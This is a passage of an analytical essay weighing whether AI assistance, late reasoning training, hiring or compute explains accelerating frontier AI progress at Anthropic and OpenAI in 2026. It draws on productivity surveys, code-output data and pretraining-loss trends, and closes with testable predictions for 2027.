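In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. According to Brinsa, the number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treats it as very loose evidence.

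Estimates of how much AI multiplies productivity at Anthropic have risen quickly. An earlier system card, described in *wunan's Shortform*, reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users of AI at the company. Anthropic later gave a figure of 4x for Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this figure, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic is indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included, without AI. The essay considers such a speed-up very unlikely.

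People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), participants estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a median of 3. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain in speed overstates the gain in value because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have left undone, some of which isn't worth much.

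The table uses Cotra's assumptions in reverse, to calculate the overall pace of progress that a reported labour speed-up would produce. Each range runs from the result if efficiency once supplied half of all progress to the result if it supplied two thirds. The table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower all the results.

| Report | Labour speed-up | Overall pace it would produce |
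|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, for March 2025 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| METR's survey, for March 2026 | 2× | 1.2× to 1.3× |
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 4× | 1.5× to 1.7× |
| Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 12× | 2.2× to 2.6× |

AI assistance alone could explain a doubling only if something close to the highest self-report were accurate, and there are good reasons to doubt that. wunan cites an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. Staff who like the tools may also be more likely to vote in a Slack poll.

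Counting code avoids relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of them implied that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agreed, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because AI can produce extra lines with almost no effort. Even a productivity gain of slightly over 2 times would support an overall pace only about 1.2 or 1.3 times the old one.

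### Whether reasoning training came late

The rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. Separating Epoch AI's index by company shows that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not change pace until late 2025, and that change is visible in the public scores even without including internal models.

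nostalgebraist points out that the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, which one might expect if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning training. Each company doubled its pace once. Anthropic was slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, and it is slightly faster again now, which was enough for it to catch up and take the lead.

Anthropic released a model with reasoning training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend steepened. nostalgebraist's argument therefore works only if Anthropic adopted this training on a small scale and expanded it much later. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning in each period.

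METR's confidence about training compute doesn't by itself rule this out, because reinforcement learning can grow tenfold from a small base while total training compute rises by less than a tenth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR separate measures of pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, so METR could have spotted such an expansion, but readers can't tell whether it did.

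METR and nostalgebraist also disagree less than they seem to, because they are explaining different periods. METR's 80% figure is for October 2026, while nostalgebraist is explaining a change that began a year earlier. AI assistance takes months to affect a finished model, so any contribution it made to the faster progress of late 2025 came mostly from tools available earlier that year. If those tools made researchers 1.3 times as productive, as METR's survey suggests for March 2025, they could have sped up overall progress by only about a tenth. Something else must have caused most of the initial change, and reasoning training is a good candidate.

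This is a problem for METR, because on a straight line 1.9 times as steep as before, the extra pace is always 0.9 times the old pace. If AI supplied 0.1 to 0.3 times the old pace at first and 0.7 by October 2026, the contribution of everything else must have fallen from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.2. Reasoning training's contribution might have shrunk like this as the training became expensive, but it would be a coincidence if AI's grew at just the same rate. Alternatively, the trend may not be straight. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, but there are too few models to tell.

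Hiring and research compute are two other possible causes. Two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR named hiring as an important factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but hiring at a constant rate would not change the slope. Growth in research compute may have accelerated more. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and some of that money can pay for experiments that aren't counted in training compute.

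### A possible second acceleration at OpenAI

If good agents speed up research at Anthropic, they should also speed it up at OpenAI, where late adoption of reasoning training can no longer explain faster progress. OpenAI published two sets of relevant data in November 2026.

One of them shows a sharp acceleration. OpenAI measured how well 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November than it had from GPT-3.5 to the start of 2026.

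This would be hard to explain by reasoning training, which comes after the stage that the test measures. But AI assistance isn't necessarily responsible either. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply the improvements to increasingly large runs, using compute it already had. On this account, people did most of the research, and the slow period before 2026 makes the later pace look more unusual than it is.

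The other data concern OpenAI's researchers. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that their AI use had risen about tenfold since July and their code output had followed a similar trend, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's attribution, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should have had a similar effect.

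The number of experiments at OpenAI could also have stayed level because compute limits how many it can run. Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute doesn't grow any faster, so AI could still help by improving the choice and design of experiments. But the researcher quoted by METR said the benefit at Anthropic was that people tried many more ideas. If compute prevents that at OpenAI, it may soon do so at Anthropic, and the square-root rule would then overestimate how much AI helps.

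### What should happen next

The explanations make different predictions, some of which the public will be able to check.

| Main cause | Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Other leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model | Back to the old slope, from a higher level | No effect |
| Late reasoning training | Slower, as reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to expand quickly | No new acceleration |
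| AI assistance | As fast as now or faster | A similar acceleration, with a delay |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing, illustrates the second prediction. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share is already so high that it may not be able to double again.

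This slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's record score implies that Epoch AI's index had risen at about 28 points a year since June, or 20 after allowing for revisions. Five months is a short period, and several strong releases close together can raise the rate temporarily. But anyone who expects Anthropic's speed-up to fade with reasoning training would now have to expect that to happen in 2027.

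If AI assistance caused the speedup, research could become much faster still. Lifland and colleagues now think AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what follows. Better models add research labour, which adds research effort, which produces better models, but this process speeds itself up only if each step is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. METR's findings mostly concern the first steps. If Anthropic's pace stayed at double its old rate while its models kept improving, that would suggest the feedback is weak.

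On the public evidence, a single larger model is the least likely explanation, because too many later models score above the old trend. Late reasoning training explains the change in late 2025 more convincingly than AI assistance does. AI is probably an important cause of the acceleration of October 2026, because even a fourfold labour speed-up would produce at least half of a doubling. The claim that it accounts for 80% depends on accepting either METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see or self-reports that METR considers weak. A quarterly record of Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning since 2024 would help more than another benchmark in deciding between late reasoning training and AI assistance, and METR has already seen measures of that kind.
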